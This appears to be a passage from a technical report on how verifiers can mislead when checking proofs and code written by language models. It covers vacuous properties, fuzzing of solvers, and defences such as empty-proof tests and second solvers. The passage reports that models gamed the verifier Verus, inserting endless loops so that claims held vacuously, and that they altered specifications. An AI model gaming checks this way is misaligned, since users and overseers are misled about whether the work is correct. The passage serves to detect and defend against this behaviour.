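The model first claimed that the property was false and gave a ten-step run as a counterexample. A second model, acting as reviewer, found that the first step was impossible because, with three or more computers, starting an election required the set of messages to equal two different sets at once. The first model then proved the property. The proof is correct, but the property holds only because no computer in a cluster of two or more can become a candidate.

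One test for such cases is to run the verifier with an empty proof. Strelbytska and colleagues used this kind of check on translations made by language models and discarded 1,235 of 13,608 as trivial or vacuous. It would not have caught the mistake in the leader property, which needed a real proof. A proof that nothing bad happens is more convincing if the verifier also confirms that something can happen. In the leader example, checking whether some computer eventually becomes leader can reveal the mistake, because none does in any run with three or more computers.

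### Errors in the verifier

In all these cases, a verifier's answer could be correct for the text it received and still mislead the user. Verifiers also have faults, such as the false "unsat" answers and the bugs in Lean's kernel described earlier.

Fuzzing is a common way to look for such bugs. A fuzzer generates many formulas whose answers are known in advance and checks whether the solver's answers match. For example, it might choose x = 5 and y = 2, then write conditions that these values satisfy, such as xy = 10 and x > y. If the solver answers "unsat", it has a soundness bug, and a verifier that relies on it could accept a false claim. Fuzzing has exposed soundness bugs in widely used solvers, including Z3.

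VeruSyn's models exploited a gap in what Verus checked, but the solver did not give a wrong answer. Verus did not yet require a proof that every loop terminates, and one model put an endless loop just before the end of a function. Since the function never returns, every claim about its result is vacuously true, just as {P} S {Q} holds for any Q when S loops forever. Users would normally expect a verified function to return.

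Verus now requires a termination argument for every loop. VeruSyn's developers had a language model update the programs that the new version rejected, and 6.9 million of the 7.7 million then passed. Other parts of the language had also changed, so it is unclear how many of the programs that still failed had relied on endless loops.

None of the tricks listed by Bursuc and colleagues, Strelbytska and colleagues, or VeruSyn's developers depends on a solver giving a wrong answer. This is only weak evidence that models do not exploit solver bugs, because the filters look for altered statements, added assumptions and other known patterns. A proof that exploits a solver bug could contain none of these, and it would then count as a success.

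Training a model on every proof that passes could make the problem worse, because the model may learn to trigger a solver bug, just as VeruSyn's models learned to change specifications. A filter that only examines the text might miss this. A second solver, or a small program that checks the first solver's recorded reasoning, would be much more likely to catch the error.
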